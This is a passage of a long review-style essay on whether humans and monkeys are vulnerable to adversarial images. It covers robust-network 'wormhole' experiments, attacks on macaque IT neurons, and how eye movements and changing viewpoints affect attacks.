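The result of a forced choice also depends on the alternatives the experimenter offers. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed an earlier report of agreement between people and networks and ran five new experiments. They argued that the agreement was weak and varied with the images and the task design.

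Elsayed and colleagues found larger effects, but a follow-up without the time limit leaves some doubt about their cause. Fifty people sorted cats and dogs at their own pace, and made errors on 13.5% of pictures with crafted changes and 8.9% of pictures with flipped changes. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the crafted changes may partly have covered details people needed. That objection doesn't apply to the aeroplane pictures, but they show only a bias between two wrong answers.

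### Using robust networks as guides

Robust networks often have perceptually aligned gradients, which means that following them towards a target class makes an image look more like that class to people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used such artificial neural networks (ANNs) to design image changes intended to alter what people see.

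Four versions of ResNet-50 served as guide networks, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Each starting photograph showed an animal from one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Projected gradient descent then altered the photograph in one of two ways, without using any human judgments. For the disruption test, each step made the guide network worse at classifying the animal correctly, regardless of which wrong category it gave instead. For the targeted test, each step moved the network's output towards one of the other eight categories, chosen beforehand, so one dog photograph yielded eight altered versions.

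The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each trial showed one picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen, then nine labelled buttons in random positions. People had unlimited time to choose the category that best described the picture. The researchers included plain circles and triangles among the photographs to detect lapses of attention, and corrected each person's results for those lapses. The correction was small because the average lapse rate was about 5%.

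Image changes with an ℓ2 norm of 30, designed with the guide trained at a budget of 3, moved about 90% of people's reports away from the original category. People's error rate was 11.6% on unaltered photographs and only 13.4% with random noise of the same norm, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the study. Changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect.

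In the targeted test at the same budget, people reported the chosen category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending in a random photograph of the target category until the change reached the budget, but this did not raise the rate above baseline at any budget up to 30.

The 60% figure is more informative than the 90% figure. People had no "can't tell" option, so a change that only made the dog unrecognizable would have spread their answers across the other eight categories, at about 12% each. A choice among nine categories is also harder to sway than a choice between two, and the correct category was always available. Still, this too was a forced choice. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, although the pictures were often unconvincing for some targets.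 A hint of a fish may be enough to make someone choose "fish" when the picture contains nothing else, but in a photograph of a dog the hint has to compete with the dog.

The effect also appeared with other photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time when the starting pictures came from a different collection of the same animals, and 55% of the time when they were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. The method also worked, though somewhat less well, for new targets such as koalas and lobsters. At an ℓ2 norm of 20, viewers who had 800 milliseconds to look at the picture were misled about as often as those who had 200. Gaziv and colleagues call the altered pictures "wormholes" because a short step in the space of possible images takes the viewer to a distant category.

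The study compared people with a second copy of the robust guide, which had the same design but was trained separately from a different random start. Neither the people nor this copy had been used to design the image changes, so the attack had to transfer to both. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as it disrupted the copy.

### Is an ℓ2 norm of 30 a small change?

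If the altered photograph now shows a cat, people who report a cat have made no mistake. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had already shown that smaller budgets can also allow a change in what an image shows. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change with a norm of 22. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. A good classifier should ignore the noise and respond to the pineapple, but the two changes are equal under an ℓ2 budget. The change does not have to be a pasted object. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print.

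Tramèr and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. One of the researchers redrew 50 digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. For 88% of the altered images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. A network mathematically guaranteed to have 87% robust accuracy against changes of that size agreed with the judges on only 12% of the images, because it kept giving the original labels. By the error-region definition, the network was wrong where it disagreed with the judges. The researchers also proved that a better measure of distance would be hard to find, since one that always ranked pictures with the same label as closer than pictures with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

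Gaziv and colleagues treat small image changes that alter what people see as exceptions to the general stability of human vision. They call a change with a norm of up to 30 small because random noise of that size barely affects people's answers. They also point out that blending in a picture of the target fails at that size, so moving an image toward such a picture is not enough. Two natural photographs, they note, typically differ by about 130, more than four times as much.

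None of these grounds is strong. People's resistance to random noise does not predict their resistance to a designed change of the same norm, as the goldfinch example shows. Squared differences add up over pixels, so with a typical distance of 132, a budget of 30 can replace (30/132)², or about 5%, of an average photograph. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, that is a square of about 51 by 51 pixels, large enough for a small pineapple. Blending spreads the same budget over the whole picture, moving every pixel less than a quarter of the way towards the new photograph, and leaves only a faint trace of the target. Its failure shows that a crude method uses the budget inefficiently. The distance between natural photographs also overstates the change needed to alter what people see, because two random photographs differ in background and lighting as well as in what they show.

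Pasting doesn't explain the wormholes either. It works on a goldfinch that takes up little of the picture, but if a dog fills the frame, a frog 51 pixels wide leaves most of the dog in view, and people might well still report a dog. Gaziv and colleagues drew their starting photographs at random from each category, without selecting for small animals. Pasting a small target object into the same photographs would have been a more demanding comparison than blending.

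The better question is whether the robust guide added real features of the target to the pictures or exploited some quirk of human vision. If it added real features, viewers were largely describing what was there rather than being fooled. The results at longer viewing times favour this explanation. Elsayed and colleagues could say they had fooled their hurried viewers because unhurried ones still saw the original class. With the wormhole images, looking longer made little difference, at least up to 800 milliseconds.

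### Making pictures easier to recognise

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, ran the same procedure in the opposite direction, using a robust ResNet-50 to push pictures further towards their correct category. In the first experiment, 62 people saw each animal picture for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They were right about 75% of the time with the original photographs and 84% with versions whose changes had an ℓ2 norm of 20. Three standard photo-enhancement tools had no significant effect on accuracy, even though they changed the pictures more on average.

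Talbot and colleagues then used the altered pictures for teaching. People learned to tell apart four similar species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous colon tissue. In the early trials, one group saw pictures that the network rated as easy, with changes that began at an ℓ2 norm of 8 and halved with each block of trials. A control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. Both groups then took a test on new, unaltered pictures.

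| Accuracy on unaltered test pictures (chance 25%) | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 47% | 38% |
| Altered pictures only | 58% | 45% |
| Altered pictures and easy ones first | 60% | 47% |

Across the three tasks, the full method increased people's margin above chance by 33% to 72% and cut training time by 20% to 23%. The middle row matters most because it separates the effect of altering the pictures from the effect of choosing easy ones.

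These experiments avoid the labelling problem because a moth's species doesn't depend on what the viewer says. People who had learned from altered pictures did better on unaltered ones, so the changes must have brought out features that real moths have. In one species, the guide enlarged the distinctive wing spots. The guide could also exaggerate, and strong changes tended to turn pictures of harmless moles into similar smooth blobs, which makes the contrast with melanoma clear but hides how varied such moles are.

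A guide that draws real moth features when it moves an image towards the correct species probably draws real cat features when it moves a dog picture towards "cat". The wormhole images then look more like repainting with very small changes than a trick that exploits a fault in human vision. They are adversarial examples for people under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, many of them probably aren't, though nobody can say how many without a better way to determine the correct label. A useful test would be to give new viewers unlimited time and let them answer "a dog with odd markings" or "something between a dog and a cat", instead of offering only the nine buttons that Gaziv and colleagues used.

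### What does this mean for the crocodile conjecture?

These results don't refute the conjecture, which covers only changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 3.9. Even with their best guide, Gaziv and colleagues needed a norm of 9 to get people to report the target 10% of the time. That is a real effect, since people chose each of the eight wrong categories only about 1.5% of the time, on average, when the photographs were unaltered. But it required more than twice the conjecture's limit, and reaching 60% required nearly eight times that limit.

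| Experiment | Largest root-mean-square change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, 2/255 | 0.8% of the pixel range | Unlimited | 52% of paired choices went the designed way |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ℓ2 9 | 2.3% | 200 ms | Reports of the target passed 10% |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ℓ2 30 | 7.7% | 200 ms | 60% of reports named the target |
| Elsayed and colleagues, 32/255 | 12.5% | 63 or 71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped changes |

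Only the first row lies within the conjecture's limit of 1.0%, and the effect there was a slight bias that people didn't notice. The kind of budget also matters, because only an ℓ2 budget lets a guide concentrate its changes where they matter most, such as around an animal's eyes. Gaziv and colleagues also made pictures under ℓ∞ budgets comparable in size to their ℓ2 budgets, but relied on visual inspection to judge that the effects were similar.

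The wormholes do undermine the broader belief that human perception is stable against any change so small that random noise of the same size has no effect. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture, in short, that humans don't suffer from adversarial examples. Without a limit on the size of the change, that claim now depends on whether the altered pictures still count as pictures of dogs. They doubted that a crocodile could appear among the bananas because a tiny change can't do much to an outline. That reason no longer applies at an ℓ2 norm of 30, which lets a robust network draw recognisable parts of another animal.

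None of these studies ran a direct test, though one would be easy to do. An experimenter could use the best robust networks to guide changes within an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, then ask people to choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The effect grows slowly as larger changes are allowed, which suggests that the attack would fail, but it would be a far more serious attempt than one using an ordinary network.

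### Why surrogates can only underestimate human vulnerability

An attack that succeeds at a norm of 30 proves that the smallest change able to alter people's reports is 30 or less. It can't show how much less. Suppose that a person's tendency to answer "cat" rises in proportion to each small step, and that g is the gradient of this tendency. The best possible change with norm ε raises it by ‖g‖ × ε. A change designed on a surrogate raises it by only

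C × ‖g‖ × ε

where C, as in the query calculations, measures how well the surrogate's direction matches the person's own gradient, with 1 for a perfect match. An attacker who relies on the surrogate therefore needs 1/C times the norm of an ideal attacker. If C were 0.1, an ideal attacker could achieve at a norm of 3 what Gaziv and colleagues achieved at 30. People's responses surely don't stay proportional over such large steps, and nobody knows C, so this is an illustration of how much a surrogate could hide and not an estimate.

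The twofold gap between people and the second copy of the network is ambiguous for the same reason. People may be half as sensitive as the copy, or they may be just as sensitive but the changes match their gradients only half as well as the copy's. The second explanation would hardly be surprising, since the copy has the same design and training as the guide.

An attack can fail because of the network used to guide it, even when people are vulnerable. Human viewers were equally vulnerable throughout, but the measured disruption at a norm of 30 rose from almost nothing with the ordinary guide to about 90% with the guide trained at a budget of 3. Testing only ordinary networks would have wrongly suggested that people resist changes of this size. More adversarial training is not always better, since the guide trained at a budget of 10 was slightly less efficient than the one trained at 3. A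 different kind of guide might do better than both. There is plenty of room for improvement, since Reznik and Sipper (2026) found in one comparison, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, that four robust networks predicted individual people's choices no better than chance.

Gaziv and colleagues call their figures lower bounds and add that the guide networks may lead to wormholes that don't exist for people. They relied mainly on one network design, and because they pooled different viewers' answers, they would have missed weaknesses peculiar to one person. Their bound applies to changes in what people report, and those changes are errors only when the picture still shows the original animal.

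Brain recordings offer another way to check how well a surrogate matches biological vision, one that doesn't require the viewer to categorize the image. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) have since used robust networks to steer the activity of chosen groups of neurons in monkeys.

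## How sensitive are visual neurons when an attacker can record from them?

The surrogates used against people so far have been networks not fitted to a brain. An attacker who can record from visual neurons can do better by fitting the surrogate to the neurons under attack and checking each attack against their real responses. Researchers do this mainly in macaque monkeys, because it requires implanting electrodes. They usually record from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognizing objects. Many neurons there respond strongly to some kinds of object and weakly to others.

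### Six days of attacks on one monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed such an attack in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They tested it on 21 recording sites in the IT cortex of one monkey. A site is the spot where an electrode picks up the activity of one neuron or a few neighbouring ones. The attack ran in a loop over six days:

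1. Show the monkey pictures and record how strongly each site responds.
2. Fit a neural network to the recordings, so that it predicts each site's response to any picture.
3. Follow the fitted network's gradient to find small image changes that should alter a site's response as much as possible.
4. Show the monkey the changed pictures and record the real responses.
5. Add the new recordings to the old ones, fit the network again and design new attacks.

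Some sites fire much more than others, and a unit in an artificial network has no firing rate at all, so raw changes in response can't be compared. Guo and colleagues therefore used a normalized adversarial sensitivity, which divides the change that an attack causes by the amount the response normally varies. If f(x) is the response to picture x, then

sensitivity at ε = average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ] / [ normal variation of f across natural pictures ]

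A sensitivity of 1 means that the attack changes the response about as much as it normally varies between pictures.

By this measure, the monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a network with ordinary training, but slightly more sensitive than the units of robust networks. This suggests that copying single IT neurons would add little to the robustness that adversarial training already achieves, although many researchers had expected that copying the brain's internal representations would make networks robust.

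The attacks could also reverse a site's preferences. One site responded most strongly to pictures of pressure gauges, but after small changes to the pictures it responded most strongly to dogs. The study's main text gives the average ℓ2 norm of such changes as slightly above 2.5, but a caption gives the average as 4.0 ± 1.6 and lists 2.5 for one example site. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a norm of 2.5 is a root-mean-square change of 0.6% of the pixel range, and 4.0 is a change of 1%. The limit in the crocodile conjecture is 3.9, so the average change needed to reverse a site's preference is either close to that limit or below it.

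When people viewed pictures for 100 milliseconds, they detected changes with a norm of 1 only 51% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. The reversals required larger changes, so this brief test doesn't prove that they would be invisible to someone looking carefully.

### Why the true sensitivity could be higher

The neurons' measured sensitivity is a lower bound because the attacker had to rely on a surrogate, as in the experiments on people. For the artificial units, the attacker could compute the gradient exactly, so the comparison with robust networks may make the neurons look less sensitive than they are.

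As the recordings grew from 20,000 to 100,000 samples, the effect of the attacks grew 2.7-fold. This was presumably due to the attacker learning more about the neurons rather than the neurons becoming more fragile, which suggests that limited data had weakened the earlier attacks. Nobody knows how much further the effect would have grown with another 100,000 samples.

The evidence also comes from one animal, and 21 sites are a tiny sample of an area with about 10 million neurons. Each attack targeted a single site, so the results show how easily one neuron can be disturbed but not whether an attacker could control many at once.

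### Steering a group of neurons

In their 2025 experiments, Gaziv and colleagues tried to shift the activity of a group of IT sites in a chosen pattern while disturbing the rest of the group as little as possible. Each experiment took two days. On the first day, they showed a monkey at least 10,000 natural pictures, twice each, and recorded the responses, usually from ten sites. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses and used projected gradient descent to alter photographs not used in the fitting. On the second day, they recorded the responses to the original and altered photographs, usually showing each about 40 times to average out noise. They ran six experiments in three monkeys, and one experiment used picture sequences that imitated eye movements.

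They measured the shifts in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary pictures. A site's normal range spans about 4σ. In one experiment they targeted three of seven sites, one at a time. The altered photographs raised the targets' activity by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ on average, and the other sites usually changed little. At the first target, the electrode picked up between 54 and 294 spikes a second for the original photographs and an average of 514 for the altered ones.

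Patterns that involved several of ten sites were harder to produce. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7σ, and the side effects for a single picture were about 1σ after adjusting for the number of sites. The side effects varied between pictures and partly cancelled when averaged, which raised the ratio of intended to unintended shift from 2.6 to 4.9. The 2.7σ figure may be somewhat inflated, because in three of the four experiments behind it, eight of the ten patterns were those the fitted network had predicted would be easiest to produce.

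These experiments show that IT neurons are sensitive in more than one monkey, and that an attacker can target particular neurons with some precision. The results can't be compared directly with the reversals at a norm of 2.5 to 4, because Gaziv and colleagues limited the predicted side effects rather than the norm of the image change. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by eye. The attacker also had to design a new change for every photograph. When Gaziv and colleagues used the fitted network to look for a single change that would work on any picture, it predicted no effect.

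The fitted network predicted stronger shifts and smaller side effects than the monkeys' neurons showed. Its predicted shifts averaged between about 4σ and 10σ, depending on the pattern. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that each monkey may have peculiarities that no general network captures, that the network may model monkey vision poorly, or that the overnight fitting may have been inaccurate. To test the last explanation, they ran a simulation that replaced the monkey with units from the network itself, so that the underlying model was exactly right. Even with far more data than a monkey could provide, the ratio of intended to unintended shift was five times lower than predicted. Fitting errors can therefore cause a large shortfall even when the target is no harder to attack than the model implies.

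### Why a good predictor can be a poor attacker

More data is only part of the remedy, because two networks can predict a neuron's responses equally well and still differ greatly in how well they guide an attack on it. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one to responses to 800 natural pictures, recorded in areas of IT cortex that specialise in faces. For many sites, the two networks predicted responses to new pictures almost equally well.

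They then used each network to make 11 altered versions of each of ten photographs, graded from the lowest predicted response to the highest. The next day, they showed the pictures to the monkey. The correlation between the intended and recorded responses at five sites averaged 0.86 for the robust network's pictures and 0.47 for the ordinary network's. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network tended to change the contours of faces, while the ordinary one relied more on local texture such as hair and fur.

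Reznik and Sipper cite a later study by the group, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex* (2026), as evidence of the same advantage for adversarially trained networks. The advantage extends beyond ResNets, since *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes successful control with an adversarially trained vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture.

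Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Suppose a neuron's response is a weighted sum of image features, w · x. To predict responses to natural pictures, a model needs the right weights only for features that vary among those pictures. Natural pictures vary little in their fine, high-frequency detail, so the model can give that detail badly wrong weights without predicting noticeably worse. But an attack changes the picture in the direction of the model's weights, including the wrong ones.

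For example, suppose the neuron's true weights have length 1, and the model adds an error of length 3, at right angles to them, in a feature that never varies in natural pictures. The model still predicts every natural response perfectly. Its weights have length √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, so it predicts that an attack of norm ε along those weights will change the response by 3.16ε. But most of the attack goes into the feature the neuron ignores, and the response changes by only 0.32ε. The best possible attack would change it by ε. The model therefore overpredicts the attack's effect tenfold, and the experimenter underestimates the neuron's sensitivity about threefold.

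Adversarial training helps because it discourages a network from relying on such fragile features. In line with this, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used small adversarial changes to probe network models of the brain and reported that only the models built on robust networks had brain-like directions of sensitivity (*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*).

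Images designed to fool an ordinary network, without being fitted to the brain, have much less effect. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, scanned the brains of three people looking at pictures that AlexNet misclassified. In early visual areas, the responses to clean and attacked pictures were similar, as expected from how alike they look. Each point in such a scan averages over many neurons, so the scans couldn't have revealed disruptions in single neurons. The attacks were also aimed at AlexNet, so the result is weak evidence about what an attack fitted to those three brains could do.

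### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues asked how perception can be so robust if the neurons behind it are so sensitive. A perturbation with a norm of about 2.5 to 4 reverses a single site's preferences, but the wormhole images needed a norm of 30 before people reported the target animal more often than not.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) replied in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that this is a paradox only if a few specialised neurons signal each category. If small changes to a picture of a dog can make a "pressure gauge" neuron fire while the monkey still sees a dog, that neuron can't be how the monkey identifies the object, so the category must depend on a pattern across many neurons. They also argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust visual system, so Guo and colleagues' results imply nothing about the robustness of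 perception as a whole.

Fragile neurons don't imply fragile perception, but spreading information across many neurons doesn't by itself explain why perception is stable. An ordinary ResNet-50 also spreads its information widely, computing each class score as a weighted sum of 2,048 units, and tiny image changes still fool it. A distributed code protects the answer only if an attacker can't push many neurons the wrong way with the same small change.

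A toy sum illustrates this. Suppose a change with a norm of 2.5 is enough to move any one site, and the changes for different sites point in unrelated directions, at right angles to one another. The lengths of such changes add like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so moving 100 sites by that amount takes a norm of

2.5 × √100 = 25

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it assumes the directions are orthogonal. If all 100 sites responded to the same change, a norm of 2.5 would move them all. The result is close to the norm of 30 in the wormhole experiments only because the example uses 100 sites.

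In large populations, neurons must share many of the directions that change their responses. If the directions were all unrelated, the same sum would give a norm of 612 for 60,000 neurons, but two natural photographs typically differ by only about 130, and replacing one with the other changes the response of the whole population. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments show that neurons don't share all of these directions, since the response at one site could change greatly while the responses at six others barely changed. But the researchers chose those sites partly for their weak correlations, and the result may not hold for millions of neurons.

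### Could the rest of the brain correct or ignore the disturbance?

The brain might correct errors by comparing the activity of different neurons. Gaziv and colleagues note that their images produced patterns of activity in IT cortex that rarely occur naturally. If other neurons, or feedback from later areas, shifted such patterns back towards familiar ones, perception would stay stable even though individual neurons had responded wrongly. Nobody has shown that IT cortex does this for adversarial images. The recordings in these experiments covered only the first fraction of a second, so they could have missed a slower correction.

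Noise could provide a simpler form of protection. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose first layers imitate the early visual cortex, including its random variation. A noisy network responds slightly differently each time it sees the same picture, so each picture produces a cloud of response patterns. Under weak attacks, the clouds for the clean and attacked pictures overlapped, leaving the later layers little consistent difference to act on. But too much noise made the networks worse at recognising clean pictures.

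Noise of this kind can't easily hide the shifts that Gaziv and colleagues produced. They used only sites whose responses to two showings of the same set of pictures had a correlation of at least 0.3. At that threshold, random variation has a standard deviation of about 1.5σ. The single-site attacks shifted responses by 3.5σ to 5.4σ, which would usually be detectable even in one showing. Noise may still hide weaker disturbances, or those at earlier stages of the visual system.

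Alternatively, the areas that receive signals from IT cortex may give little weight to a disturbance in a few neurons. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015, *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates Accurately Predict*) compared recordings from monkeys with people's performance on 64 recognition tests. A weighted sum of average IT firing rates reproduced the pattern of human successes and errors. They estimate that each task draws on about 60,000 neurons. If the weights are roughly equal, even an extreme response from one neuron barely changes the total.

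Gaziv and colleagues similarly suggest that the neural code is degenerate, meaning that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same percept. An attacker who changes neurons' activity without changing the weighted sum would have a large effect on the recordings without affecting what the monkey sees. This fits the evidence well, but an attacker could instead follow the gradient of the weighted sum, looking for changes that many neurons share. The single-site experiments provide little evidence about how small such a change could be.

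Perception does respond to local disturbances in IT cortex when they are large enough. Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, made neurons in two monkeys sensitive to light, then stimulated about one cubic millimetre of IT cortex for 150 milliseconds. The monkeys learned to report whether the stimulation had occurred, and were right about 90% of the time. They did worst when the screen was blank, which suggests they noticed a distortion in the picture they were viewing.

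Shahbazi and colleagues then searched for pictures that looked to the monkeys like the effects of stimulation. A computer made random variations of a picture, kept those that the monkeys most often mistook for stimulation, and varied them again. The resulting pictures fooled the monkeys on more than 60% of showings, compared with about 3% to 6% for unoptimized pictures. One complete search took about 17 working days. This was in effect a black-box attack on a living brain, but the changes to the picture did not have to be small, and the monkeys mistakenly reported stimulation rather than confusing one kind of object with another.

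Disturbances in IT cortex can also affect recognition. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a network model to choose where to apply electric current in two macaques, and the stimulation significantly changed their choices in a visual recognition task. Later areas therefore don't discard every local disturbance in IT cortex. The result is still compatible with a readout that averages over many neurons, because such stimulation acts on many neighbouring neurons at once, whereas an image change that targets one recording site may have little effect on most of its neighbours.

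### Has anyone tested the right attack?

Perception may also be more fragile than it appears. Comparing the norm of 2.5 for neurons with the norm of 30 for people is unfair because the two attackers had very different access. Guo and colleagues fitted their surrogate to the neurons they were attacking and improved it over six days, while the wormhole images came from networks that were not fitted to the viewers. Some of the twelvefold gap could therefore reflect the weaker attack on people rather than any protection between IT cortex and perception.

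In the wormhole experiments, people and a robust network differed only about twofold when they faced the same transferred attacks. The units of robust networks are about as sensitive as IT neurons. Much of the apparent paradox might disappear if someone could attack human perception as directly as Guo and colleagues attacked neurons, although a real difference might remain.

The existing monkey experiments can't settle this, because they never tested whether an attack on the recorded neurons changed what the animal saw. Lonnqvist and colleagues say they assume the monkey wasn't fooled. Guo and colleagues asked people only whether they could detect small changes, and the attacks didn't target those people's brains. Gaziv and colleagues leave measuring the effects on perception to future work.

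In a more informative experiment, researchers would train a monkey to name categories by pressing buttons and record from as many IT sites as possible during the task. They would fit a network to both the neural responses and the choices, then use it to design small image changes that push the weighted sum of the recorded responses that best predicts the choices towards a wrong category. If the sum moved as intended but the monkey still chose correctly, something beyond those neurons would be protecting its perception. If the sum barely moved even though single sites did, either the way IT cortex spreads information across neurons would be providing the protection, or the fitted network would still be too inaccurate. If the monkey chose the wrong category at a norm near 2.5, while unhurried viewers still saw the original object, primate vision would be far more fragile than any experiment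 on people has shown.

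## Do eye movements and changing viewpoints protect human vision?

The monkeys in these experiments kept their eyes on a central dot while pictures appeared. In ordinary life, people and monkeys look around, so they see a scene as a series of glimpses from slightly different positions. A network normally receives one picture on a fixed grid of pixels. This difference might explain why people resist attacks that depend on exact pixel values. It might also hide a weakness that would appear if an attacker could control what each glimpse contained.

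### What reaches the brain

The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, samples a scene unevenly. Its cones, the cells responsible for sharp colour vision, lie closest together in the fovea, a small area at the centre of gaze. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) gives their spacing there as about 27 seconds of arc, or 27/3,600 of a degree. The pictures in the 2025 monkey experiments were 224 pixels wide and spanned 8 degrees, so each pixel was about 129 seconds of arc across. Nearly five cones therefore fit across one pixel, and at the centre of gaze the eye can resolve even pixel-sized patterns if their contrast is high enough.

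Detail and colour fade quickly away from the point where a person is looking. People see less than 1% of their visual field sharply, according to *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023). They make up for this by moving their eyes to a new point several times a second. During each pause, or fixation, the eyes still drift slightly. The two eyes also see the scene from slightly different positions, and every head movement changes both views.

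In *Foveation*, a review of uneven sampling in biological and artificial vision, Pramod and Deza (2026) warn against confusing foveation with eye movement. The distinction matters here because peripheral vision stays blurred even when an experimenter stops someone's eyes from moving.

### Why a shifted perturbation may stop working

An attack on a weighted sum works only while each tiny change matches the sign of the weight it is multiplied by. If the picture moves by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring weight, which in ordinary networks often has the opposite sign. If the signs of the changes and the weights became completely unrelated, the attack would shift the sum no more than random speckle does.

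An eye movement shifts the object and the perturbation together, so a system that gave exactly the same answer wherever a picture fell would repeat its mistake after every shift. Movement therefore protects a system only if shifting the picture disrupts the perturbation's effect more than it disrupts recognition of the object.

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues found this pattern in three networks. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a network's top five. The smallest perturbations that could fool AlexNet cut its accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping the attacked pictures to the object and enlarging the crop raised accuracy to 78.0%, and averaging over three eye-catching regions raised it to 70.8%. These perturbations were easy to undo because each was only just strong enough to work. With perturbations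 of a fixed, barely visible size, cropping improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues also designed perturbations for the cropped pictures, and these cut AlexNet's accuracy to 1.8%. A slight shift of the crop brought it back up to 76.8%. They concluded that a system could always escape the attack by switching to another crop. However, this attacker had prepared for only one crop, and a better attacker would prepare for many.

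### Attacking many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method for doing this, called expectation over transformation. (Athalye also led the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients.) The attacker chooses the altered picture x′ that solves

max over x′ of the average over t in T of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

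Here x is the original picture, and t is one way the picture might change before it reaches the network, such as a rotation or a change of lighting. T is the range of changes the attacker expects, with a probability for each. P is the probability that the network gives the target class, d measures the visible colour difference, and λ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. At each step, the attacker samples several transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and uses the average gradient to adjust the picture.

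Athalye and colleagues first altered flat pictures so that a classifier would mislabel them even after random shifts, noise, changes of brightness and size, and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. Across 1,000 pictures, the standard image classifier Inception-v3 gave the randomly chosen target class for 96.4% of the transformed versions. They then altered the surface colours of ten computer-modelled objects, with 20 target classes for each, so that the classifier would mislabel them from any angle. It gave the target class in 83.4% of views.

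They also 3D-printed two objects and photographed each one 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down. Inception-v3 recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

| Athalye and colleagues' altered object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% ("rifle") | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% ("espresso") | 31% | 10% |

To survive more kinds of change in view, a perturbation usually has to be larger, which makes it easier to see. The average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times greater for the computer-modelled objects than for the flat pictures, and people could see some of the alterations, though the objects remained recognisable. If the range of transformations is too wide, the attack becomes impossible. For example, no alteration could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

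How fast the cost grows depends on how much the views have in common. Suppose that a perturbation with a norm of 1 is enough to fool a system in any single view, and that the best perturbation for one view is one-fifth as effective in any other. An attacker who prepares for one view then needs a norm of 5 to fool the system in another. If responses are proportional to small changes, an attacker who combines the best perturbations for K views needs a norm of only

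√( K / (1 + (K − 1)/5) )

With an overlap of one-fifth, the required norm grows by a factor of 1.3 for two views, 1.9 for ten, and never more than about 2.2. That overlap is plausible for the networks Luo and colleagues tested, because their single-view perturbations had to grow about fivefold or more to work after cropping. But those perturbations were made for only one view, and this rough calculation suggests that an attacker who prepared for several would need a much smaller increase. If the views had nothing in common, the required norm would grow without limit, as the square root of the number of views. Nobody knows how much a person's successive glimpses overlap in this sense.

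### Choosing the view instead of changing the pixels

An attacker can also leave an object unaltered and look for an angle from which a network misclassifies it. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) did this with 3D models of familiar objects. Networks recognised these objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of all possible poses. ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3.

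These adversarial viewpoints solve a problem like the usual one, but the attacker searches over camera positions v instead of pixel changes:

max over v of L(f(view of the object from v), y)

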